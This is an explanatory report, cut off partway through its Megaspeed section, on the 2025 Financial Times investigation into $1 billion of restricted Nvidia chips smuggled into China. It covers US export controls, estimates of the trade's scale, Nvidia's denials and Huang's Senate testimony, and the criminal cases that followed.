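# The Financial Times report of $1 billion in Nvidia chips smuggled into China, 2025

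## What did the Financial Times report, and what was banned at the time?

On 24 July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips had entered China in about three months, although US rules barred their sale there. Singh wrote for Reuters the same day, in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*, that the newspaper based its report on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals.

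Nvidia, a Californian company, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. This suited them first to video games and later to artificial intelligence. AI developers link thousands of GPUs in data centres to train models, which means adjusting their internal settings against huge amounts of data, and then to run the finished models for users (inference). The Financial Times found three restricted Nvidia products on sale in China: the H100, its successor the H200, and the B200, the newest and fastest of the three. OpenAI, Google and Meta train their models on the B200, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*, a trade-press account of the investigation.

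### The controls before and after April 2025

Export controls are government rules that forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them for goods with both civilian and military uses. It first restricted advanced AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022, when it added them and computers containing them to its control list. BIS said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses.

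The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips. To comply, Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions of its A100 and H100 in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new threshold for performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its area. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) also announced measures against buying through third countries. Exporters now needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever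 the goods went. BIS also extended licensing to more countries after reports that controlled products were being sent to places or buyers other than those declared.

These two rounds of rules restricted the smuggled chips well before 2025. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the H100 and the Blackwell family, which includes the B200, among the restricted products. BIS reviewed applications to export the H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Exporters could apply for a licence, but the default was refusal, and some lawyers describe the effect as a bar. BIS kept this policy for the H200 until January 2026, when it began judging applications case by case.

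In April 2025 the US restricted exports of a weaker chip, the H20, which Nvidia had designed after the 2023 rules so that it could still sell it legally in China. The H20 was a modified H100 with fewer computing cores but fast memory, which suits inference. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speeds, because such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed both messages in a securities filing, and Fortune (2025) reported that the restriction also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. In its May results NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter, before the requirement took effect, and had been unable to ship another $2.5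 billion.

The B200, H100 and H200 chips in the Financial Times investigation were already banned from sale to China when Washington tightened its export controls in April 2025. The April controls restricted the less advanced H20, which had been the legal alternative. Many summaries say the chips were smuggled in the three months "after" the controls were tightened, which is accurate about the dates but easy to misread as meaning that the April controls banned those chips. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* correctly reports that the H20 controls came in April and that several Chinese distributors sold B200s from May.

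The two events are plausibly linked. The research group Epoch AI argues that the H20 requirement increased the incentive to smuggle, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that demand for the B200 rose steeply afterward. But the B200 was also a new product, so its arrival on the market may explain part of the surge.

### From server maker to data centre

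Most B200s in China were sold in eight-chip servers, which press reports often call racks. Each server comes with the supporting components and software, ready to connect to an existing data centre. Fudzilla's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips flood China’s black market* (2025) describes it as about the size of a large suitcase and weighing roughly 150 kilograms.

The trade begins with the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* reports that the Financial Times obtained photographs showing the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus on packaging and installed equipment. DigiTimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* reports that the hardware typically passes from the United States through several intermediaries in Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia and Thailand, before it enters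 China.

The chips' route through Southeast Asia is the least documented part of the story. The contracts concern sales by Chinese distributors, and according to Singh's summary, the Financial Times relied on industry experts for Southeast Asia's role. PC Gamer described the exact method of entry as disputed. Later work supports the general route. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from trade and corporate records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

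US policy towards such transit countries was unsettled. A January 2025 rule would have put most of the world under a licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May, the same month the B200 sales began. Singh reported that by July the Commerce Department was discussing new controls for countries such as Thailand, possibly from September.

Inside China, distributors in the provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui sold the chips with little secrecy. They advertised B200s, H100s and other restricted chips on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, and on Xiaohongshu, a social network known abroad as RedNote. One trader compared the choice on offer to a seafood market. According to Notebookcheck, sellers arranged on-site tests for buyers, who then collected the equipment in person. DigiTimes reported that some sellers also promised after-sales support,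 which mattered because Nvidia services only products obtained through authorised channels.

According to Notebookcheck, demand came mainly from independent data-centre operators, smaller domestic companies and organisations already on US blacklists, rather than from China's best-known technology companies, which would put their international business at risk by installing illicit hardware. The operators serve Chinese AI developers, so a large developer could, at least in principle, use a restricted chip's computing power without owning one. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s GB200 “AI Servers” Are Reportedly Being Smuggled Into China*, considered the volumes sufficient for small and medium-sized Chinese cloud providers.

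### Prices and the Gate of the Era

In July 2025 an eight-chip B200 server cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan in China (about $420,000 to $490,000), around 50% more than similar equipment in the United States. That implies a US price of about 2 million to 2.3 million yuan, or roughly $140,000 to $160,000 less per server. Freight, Chinese import duty and intermediaries' shares had to come out of that difference, but it still explains why so many people wanted to take part. According to Fudzilla, a Chinese data-centre operator told the Financial Times that export controls would not keep Nvidia's best products out and served mainly to create inefficiency and large profits for middlemen.

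The premium had been higher in mid-May, when the servers first appeared and sold for more than 4 million yuan. The price then fell by at least an eighth in two months. The cause could have been more supply, or weaker demand once buyers expected the H20 to return, but we can't tell which from the price alone. In 2026, by contrast, the price of servers with the B300, the next chip in the series, rose to about 7 million yuan as a crackdown on smuggling reduced supply, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

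The Financial Times examined one distributor in particular, an Anhui-based company that trades as Gate of the Era and was founded in February 2025, two months before the H20 restriction. From mid-May, it handled at least two large consignments of B200 servers, each of a few hundred units, and sold them either directly or through secondary distributors. The estimated proceeds were nearly $400 million of the $1 billion total. At July prices, that would be 800 to 950 servers, or about 6,500 to 7,600 chips. The number would be lower if the first consignment sold at the May price. The estimate fits the reported shipments only if each contained about 350 or more servers, or if there were further consignments.

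According to Fudzilla, a Shanghai company named China Century owns all of Gate of the Era, and advertises connections in Silicon Valley and a supply-chain hub in Singapore. Its website used to list as partners the cloud businesses of Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, three of China's largest technology groups. A logo on a supplier's website is weak evidence of a purchase. After the Financial Times asked for comment, the logo of ByteDance's service, Huoshan Cloud, disappeared from the page. Huoshan denied any part in procuring Nvidia chips, and the other two did not respond.

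Reporters also visited the distributor's registered offices. Its new headquarters was in a government-run industrial park for cryptography, where no staff had yet moved in. At its previous address they found an estate agency with no connection to the distributor. The visits did not establish who ran the operation or from where, and they are not evidence for or against the sales.

### What was illegal, and what the newspaper did not allege

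Chinese law let anyone in China buy and resell the restricted chips after paying import duties, but shipping or selling them into the country from abroad broke US rules. Some reports therefore call this a grey market, meaning trade in genuine goods outside the maker's authorised channels, while others call it a black market. Both terms fit, depending on whether one applies Chinese or US law.

US law is somewhat broader than this division suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, and it applies to foreigners as well as Americans. A reseller in Anhui may therefore have been subject to US law. But the reseller was breaking no Chinese rule on the chips, which largely explains the open advertising. It also means that enforcement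 has to concentrate on exporters and intermediaries outside mainland China, where prosecutors have since brought several cases.

The Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia took part in the sales or knew of them, and Nvidia said it had no evidence of diversion. Industry sources told the newspaper that Supermicro had built the servers that Gate of the Era sold, but nothing indicated that Supermicro knew where they would end up, and it said it complied with all US export rules. The newspaper did not suggest that Dell or Asus knew of the advertisements or the sales. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* adds that the server makers denied knowing how their products had reached the Chinese market.

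Several vendors publicly said they could supply GB200 systems, much larger machines that combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own central processors. The reporters could not verify that any had reached China, Zuhair wrote. Distributors were also interested in the B300 months before its release, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The return of the H20

In mid-July 2025, shortly before the article appeared, the US government reversed its position on the H20. NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the chip in China again and that officials had assured it of licences. According to Notebookcheck, resellers then reported a dip in B200 sales as customers considered the legal option. But DigiTimes described demand for the B200, H100 and H200 as still robust, and some buyers were unwilling to accept the H20's weaker performance.

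Buyers in July were reacting to the promise of legal H20 sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS approved the sales only in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, while the Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the chip and reportedly urged companies to avoid it. On 28 August, Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* that the company's access to the market remained uncertain. The July lull is therefore only modest evidence that a legal substitute reduces smuggling, because hardly any H20s had arrived by then. Distributors did not expect their business to end if Washington closed the Southeast Asian channels, and told the Financial Times that routes through less restricted European countries were already in use.

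## Does the billion-dollar figure hold up, and how did Nvidia answer?

At the July 2025 price of $420,000 to $490,000 for an eight-chip server, $1 billion would have bought about 2,000 to 2,400 servers, or 16,000 to 19,000 B200s. Digitimes put the markup over standard pricing at 50%, so an American buyer would have paid about $670 million for the same equipment. At the higher mid-May price, $1 billion would have bought about 14,000 chips.

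These sums treat every chip as a B200, but the Financial Times total also included H100s and H200s, which are cheaper and slower. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of all chip smuggling to China, assumes that 55% of the chips were B200s and arrives at about 24,000 chips, with the combined computing power of about 44,000 H100s. Its conversion implies that one B200 has the computing power of roughly two and a half H100s, so 16,000 to 19,000 B200s would equal 41,000 to 48,000 H100s. Uncertainty about the mix of models therefore affects the number of chips much more than the total computing power.

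### Reasons for doubt

The $1 billion figure is an estimate. According to Export Compliance Daily, the Financial Times reviewed contracts for shipments "estimated to be more than" $1 billion and relied partly on unnamed sources. The figure could be too high, because some of the servers in those contracts may never have arrived and others may have been counted twice. Gate of the Era sold some of its stock through secondary distributors, so the same server could appear in both a wholesale and a retail contract. The figure could also be too low, because many sellers were active and the reporters may have missed some sales.

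Singh wrote on the day the report appeared that Reuters could not independently verify it. Five months later, Reuters published its own evidence, which NDTV's *Explained* carried. More than 100 tenders and academic papers showed that H200s were already reaching Chinese buyers through the grey market. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) draws on procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million. Such records confirm that the trade existed but show little about its size, because 56 chips are less than 1% of the number the newspaper's figure implies.

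A criminal case gives a better idea of scale. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that people linked to the server maker Supermicro had diverted about $510 million worth of servers to China in April and May 2025. If one group moved that much in a few weeks, a billion dollars across the whole market in three months is unsurprising. But the two sums cannot be added together, because Supermicro built the servers that Gate of the Era sold, and Epoch AI notes that the indictment may cover some of the same hardware as the newspaper's investigation.

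### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI estimated the size of the smuggling trade twice, once from chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from chips sold in China. It reasoned that the two estimates should roughly agree because every smuggled chip has to go through both stages.

The first estimate starts from alleged cases of diversion in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. They then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which is the largest source of uncertainty. Their central guess was that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade, with a range from 10% to 80%. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

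For the second estimate, which covers the market inside China, the researchers multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold. For 2025 they allowed for between 20 and 200 vendors, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a broker. The median was 700,000 chips.

They combined the two in a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity. The median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers use over the internet, which US rules generally permit.

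By these numbers, the Financial Times found a small part of the trade. Its 44,000 H100-equivalents are about 9% of the study's median of 480,000 for 2025. But the report covered only three months. If smuggling had run at an even pace all year, the newspaper's figure would be a little over a third of the study's median for those months.

The researchers used the newspaper's investigation as an input, so their study is not an independent check on it. They raised the upper limit on sales per vendor for April to July 2025 to allow for an operation as large as Gate of the Era. The diversion estimate has a different weakness. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, Supermicro and the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, and the Megaspeed case is based on press reports of missing chips.

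An older estimate supports the same conclusion. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). That median averages 35,000 chips a quarter, more than the Financial Times found in three months of 2025. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, $1 billion is believable for the sales that reporters could trace, and probably too low for the whole trade.

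### Nvidia's claim that there was no evidence

Nvidia was already dismissing accounts of smuggling before the Financial Times published its own. At the end of April 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, called for tighter export controls and stronger enforcement. It mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should compete rather than "tell tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*. It also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic answered that shell companies and smuggling were well documented. Nvidia had its own commercial interest in the dispute, since tighter controls would reduce its sales abroad.

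On 17 May Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a broader claim, telling Bloomberg in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025). His reasons were that the systems were too big to smuggle easily and that customers monitored themselves because they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

The first reason applied to only some of Nvidia's products. Huang was talking about Grace Blackwell, a system with up to 72 GPUs that weighs nearly two tons. An eight-chip B200 server weighs about 150 kilograms, and Gate of the Era began handling large consignments of them that month.

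There was also public evidence of smuggling by then. Singapore was already investigating whether shipments of Nvidia chips had broken US rules. In 2024, as Epoch AI recounts, the Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell such chips, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000. Huang could have said that Nvidia had no proof against any particular customer, but his statement covered any diversion at all, and open advertisements with prices were evidence against it.

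Huang repeated the claim on 20 November 2025, the day the Justice Department announced arrests for exporting AI technology to China. In December Nvidia responded to reports that smugglers were setting up data centres to pass inspection, then dismantling them and shipping the contents to China. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Reports of an Elaborate Chinese GPU Smuggling Operation Are Far Fetched* quotes the company as saying it had seen no "substantiation" of such "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them. This denial was much narrower than the one in May because it concerned one method of smuggling.

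### Does smuggled hardware pay?

When the Financial Times published its investigation in July 2025, Nvidia added a second argument, that smuggling was not worthwhile. A spokesperson told CNBC that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", according to Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025). Nvidia said such data centres would lack its service and support. It repeated the argument in 2026, calling diversion "a recipe for failure" in April, and in June Huang told shareholders that data centres built from smuggled products were a dead end, as The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reported.

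In July 2025, buyers in China paid 50% more than American customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chips without support are nearly worthless. The Standard reported that a server with eight B300s cost about $1 million in China in April 2026 and $550,000 in the United States, a premium of roughly 80%. Late in 2025, the premium had been closer to 15%. Growing demand for computing power and the crackdown on smuggling increased it. Thubron reports in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that a later Financial Times survey of traders found prices above 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

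Buyers were also considering smuggled chips after the US government approved exports of the H200 in December 2025. Chinese customs officers held the chips at the border, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes customers who needed chips urgently and were thinking of turning to resellers, even though resellers charged 50% more than the official Chinese list price.

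Sellers and repair shops have partly replaced Nvidia's support. Some sellers promised after-sales service, and Kumar (2025), in *Over $1billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China*, cites a Reuters report that repair shops in Shenzhen serviced up to 500 banned chips a month. Repairs on that scale suggest that the chips fail often enough to be a real cost.

Nvidia's argument is stronger for some buyers than for others. The Standard reported that rents had reached as much as 190,000 yuan a month by April 2026. At that rate, an operator who paid 7 million yuan for a B300 server would need about three years to recover the price, not counting electricity or repairs, and would have no warranty. At the late-2025 price of 4 million yuan, it would have taken less than two years. Huang's point about support applies best to very large installations, where hardware, software and networking have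 to work as one system, and is less convincing for a small operator adding a few eight-chip servers to an existing data centre.

Smuggled hardware costs more and carries more risk than the same hardware bought legally in another country. But for a Chinese company that cannot buy it legally, the alternatives are domestic chips, rented computing power or nothing, and many evidently still found smuggled hardware worth the price.

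### Huang's Senate testimony

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this publicly before. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia's chips pass through computer makers, data centres and cloud companies, and he said Nvidia could not control every step.

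Huang did not concede that Nvidia had done anything wrong. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that to his knowledge Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of misleading investors and the public with his earlier assurances. "It was not a lie," he replied, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He explained that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

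Huang's own timeline makes his earlier statements hard to defend. He testified, according to NPR, that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia's inspectors later got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of its equipment, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Neither the investigation nor the inspectors' impression proves diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. But Huang already knew of the investigation in May 2025, when he said there was no evidence of any diversion. He repeated the claim in November, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

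Nvidia's beliefs also matter legally. In a June 2026 letter to the company, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren had cited BIS guidance on warning signs. An exporter that goes ahead with a sale despite a warning sign it cannot explain risks being treated as having known about the violation, and deliberately ignoring evidence can make the penalty worse. The legal question is therefore what Nvidia knew, or should have asked, about Megaspeed between 2024 and June 2025. In the letter, Warren also asked what records the board's audit committee had received to support the claim that there was "no evidence". At the hearing, another Democrat, Catherine Cortez Masto, said she could not tell whether Huang's answers reflected "willful blindness or just plain incompetence".

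Senators from both parties also questioned Huang about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the relationship among the main subjects of the hearing. The relationship raised a possible conflict of interest, because Megaspeed was a customer whose compliance Nvidia was supposed to check. Huang said he had never given her sensitive or confidential information. Senators called for subpoenas to make Nvidia's directors and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testify about what they had known.

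The sales that the Financial Times traced were worth little to Nvidia. The servers would have cost $670 million at US prices. Even if Nvidia had received all of that, it would be about 0.3% of the company's $216 billion revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Culper Research, a short-seller that profits when a company's share price falls, has alleged that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in that year, partly through smuggling. Nvidia reported that about 9% of its total revenue came from China and Hong Kong.

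### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia's broader objection to export controls does not depend on how much smuggling takes place. In the spring of 2025 Huang told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that demand would remain in any market Nvidia was absent from, and that Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, would meet it. Nvidia also argues that China has half of the world's AI researchers and can build what it cannot buy. In his Senate statement Huang argued on security grounds that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology.

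The smuggling trade is evidence against part of Nvidia's argument, because Chinese buyers would not pay such premiums for illicit Nvidia chips if domestic ones were good substitutes. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) attributes the incentive to smuggle to the American chips' better performance, larger supply and more mature software. But Nvidia's argument is mainly about the longer run, and the premiums do not show whether lost sales will help Huawei catch up. The Chinese government has also urged companies to buy domestic chips, so Huawei might have gained customers even without US controls. In June 2026 Huang told shareholders that Nvidia had earned nothing from its licences to sell the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports.

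### New compliance posts

Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls on 17 November 2026, while Huang was temporarily out of office. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, with two other directors as members. The committee must meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. Under the original plan, Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams would report directly to the committee and to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress.

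Huang then returned to his post, and on 30 November Nvidia changed its plan so that a new chief compliance officer will report to him and the board rather than through a committee. A chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security will also report to him, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). Nvidia also said foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips must use its location-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

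John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expected the compliance job to be largely ceremonial and thought it might even give Huang more freedom by creating an appearance of oversight. Adrian Balfour, head of the advisory firm Envorso, considered it normal for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. He thought the important question was which of them controlled the officer's hiring, dismissal and pay. Nvidia was still considering outside candidates for the job, and it did not respond when Reuters asked why all three officials would report to Huang.

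## What have investigators and prosecutors found since?

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the US Justice Department announced at least six criminal cases over Nvidia chips bound for China. Much of the detail comes from indictments and has not been proven in court. The most prominent defendant is not due in court until May 2027.

Prosecutors in Los Angeles brought the first case within weeks of the Financial Times report. They accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of exporting AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*).

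In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, the same route the newspaper's sources had described. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never done a property deal. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly carried 400 A100s, the model before the H100. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The completed shipments were small and came before the B200 reached the Chinese market, so the case supports the newspaper's account of the route more than its account of the volume.

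### Operation Gatekeeper and the H200 decision

In the next case, Operation Gatekeeper, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice made the case public on 8 December. Its *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives a value of at least $160 million for the H100s and H200s involved between October 2024 and May 2025. This includes chips that Hsu and others only attempted to export, so the amount that reached China was probably lower. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China to help pay for the scheme.

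Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Gong's workers allegedly removed Nvidia's labels in US warehouses and replaced them with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers then described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled goods and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

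On the day of the Gatekeeper announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The H200 was one of the two chips Hsu had admitted smuggling. Trump's decision did not make Hsu's conduct legal, because exporters still needed a licence. The new policy took effect in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but not the B200.

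The two announcements were awkward together because a US attorney described the smuggled chips as "the building blocks of AI superiority" just as the president agreed to allow sales of one of those models, the H200, to China. The policies can be consistent in principle, since licences let the government choose the buyers, and legal sales might draw customers away from smugglers. But Chinese customs officers held up the H200s, so the decision has provided little evidence on whether legal sales reduce smuggling.

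### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian company. The newspaper's industry sources said it built the servers that Gate of the Era sold. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert Supermicro's servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who was a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, who was an outside broker. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

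The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme that used an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed its executives to order servers as if for the company's own use, and worked with them to prepare false documents so that Supermicro would approve the sales. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. The buyer had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

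The unnamed company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the department's release. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) instead gives that figure as the value of the technology the defendants conspired to divert. The release says at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, but gives no total for the whole scheme.

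To hide that servers were missing, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummies, non-working copies of Supermicro's machines. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), although the real ones had allegedly already gone to China. In December a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummies, shortly before a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

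Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November and reports that he must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Sun's plea makes it very likely that a smuggling scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

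The case supports the Financial Times report with largely independent evidence. Prosecutors rely on encrypted messages and surveillance footage, while the newspaper relied on Chinese sales contracts. The dates also fit, because large consignments of B200 servers reached Gate of the Era in mid-May, just as the $510 million in alleged diversions was ending. According to Freifeld, the indictment lists the B200, H100 and H200 as controlled products, the same three chips the newspaper found on sale. If the $510 million reflects US prices, the servers would have sold for about $765 million in China at that summer's 50% markup, or about three-quarters of the newspaper's total.

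Nobody can yet say how many of these servers were among those the newspaper traced. The department's release does not name the Chinese buyers, and the newspaper did not establish who had supplied the distributors from abroad. Some of the diverted servers may have gone to data centres without passing through a distributor, and Gate of the Era may have had other suppliers. Investigators could match the two sets using serial numbers or testimony from someone who knew the buyers. Sun may be able to provide that testimony, since he allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China.

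### Other cases in 2026

Company checks have stopped some attempts. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English over a plan to send chips from a California hardware company to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. These men were outsiders trying to deceive a supplier, whereas the Supermicro defendants included two of the company's senior staff.

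On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan and Supermicro employees, in connection with 130 servers containing B300 chips. It called the manager, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China, where they would have been worth about $74 million at April 2026 prices. The charges do not show that Nvidia's leaders knew of the scheme. But if prosecutors prove them, Nvidia will find it harder to describe diversion as a problem only among its customers.

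In February 2025, before the Financial Times report, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer in California, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and sent the goods through other countries. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, a more serious claim than a sale to a private data centre.

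Using public records, C4ADS found that most of the Chinese universities and research institutes that bought restricted chips had ties to the government and the defence industry. Their purchases were easy to miss because the chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. The 50 diverted shipments C4ADS traced were worth $13.4 million, less than 3% of the $510 million in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that were explicitly named in documents, and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

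### Megaspeed

The evidence about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, comes mainly from customs data, site visits and internal business records. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Thairath Online, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, reports that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips.

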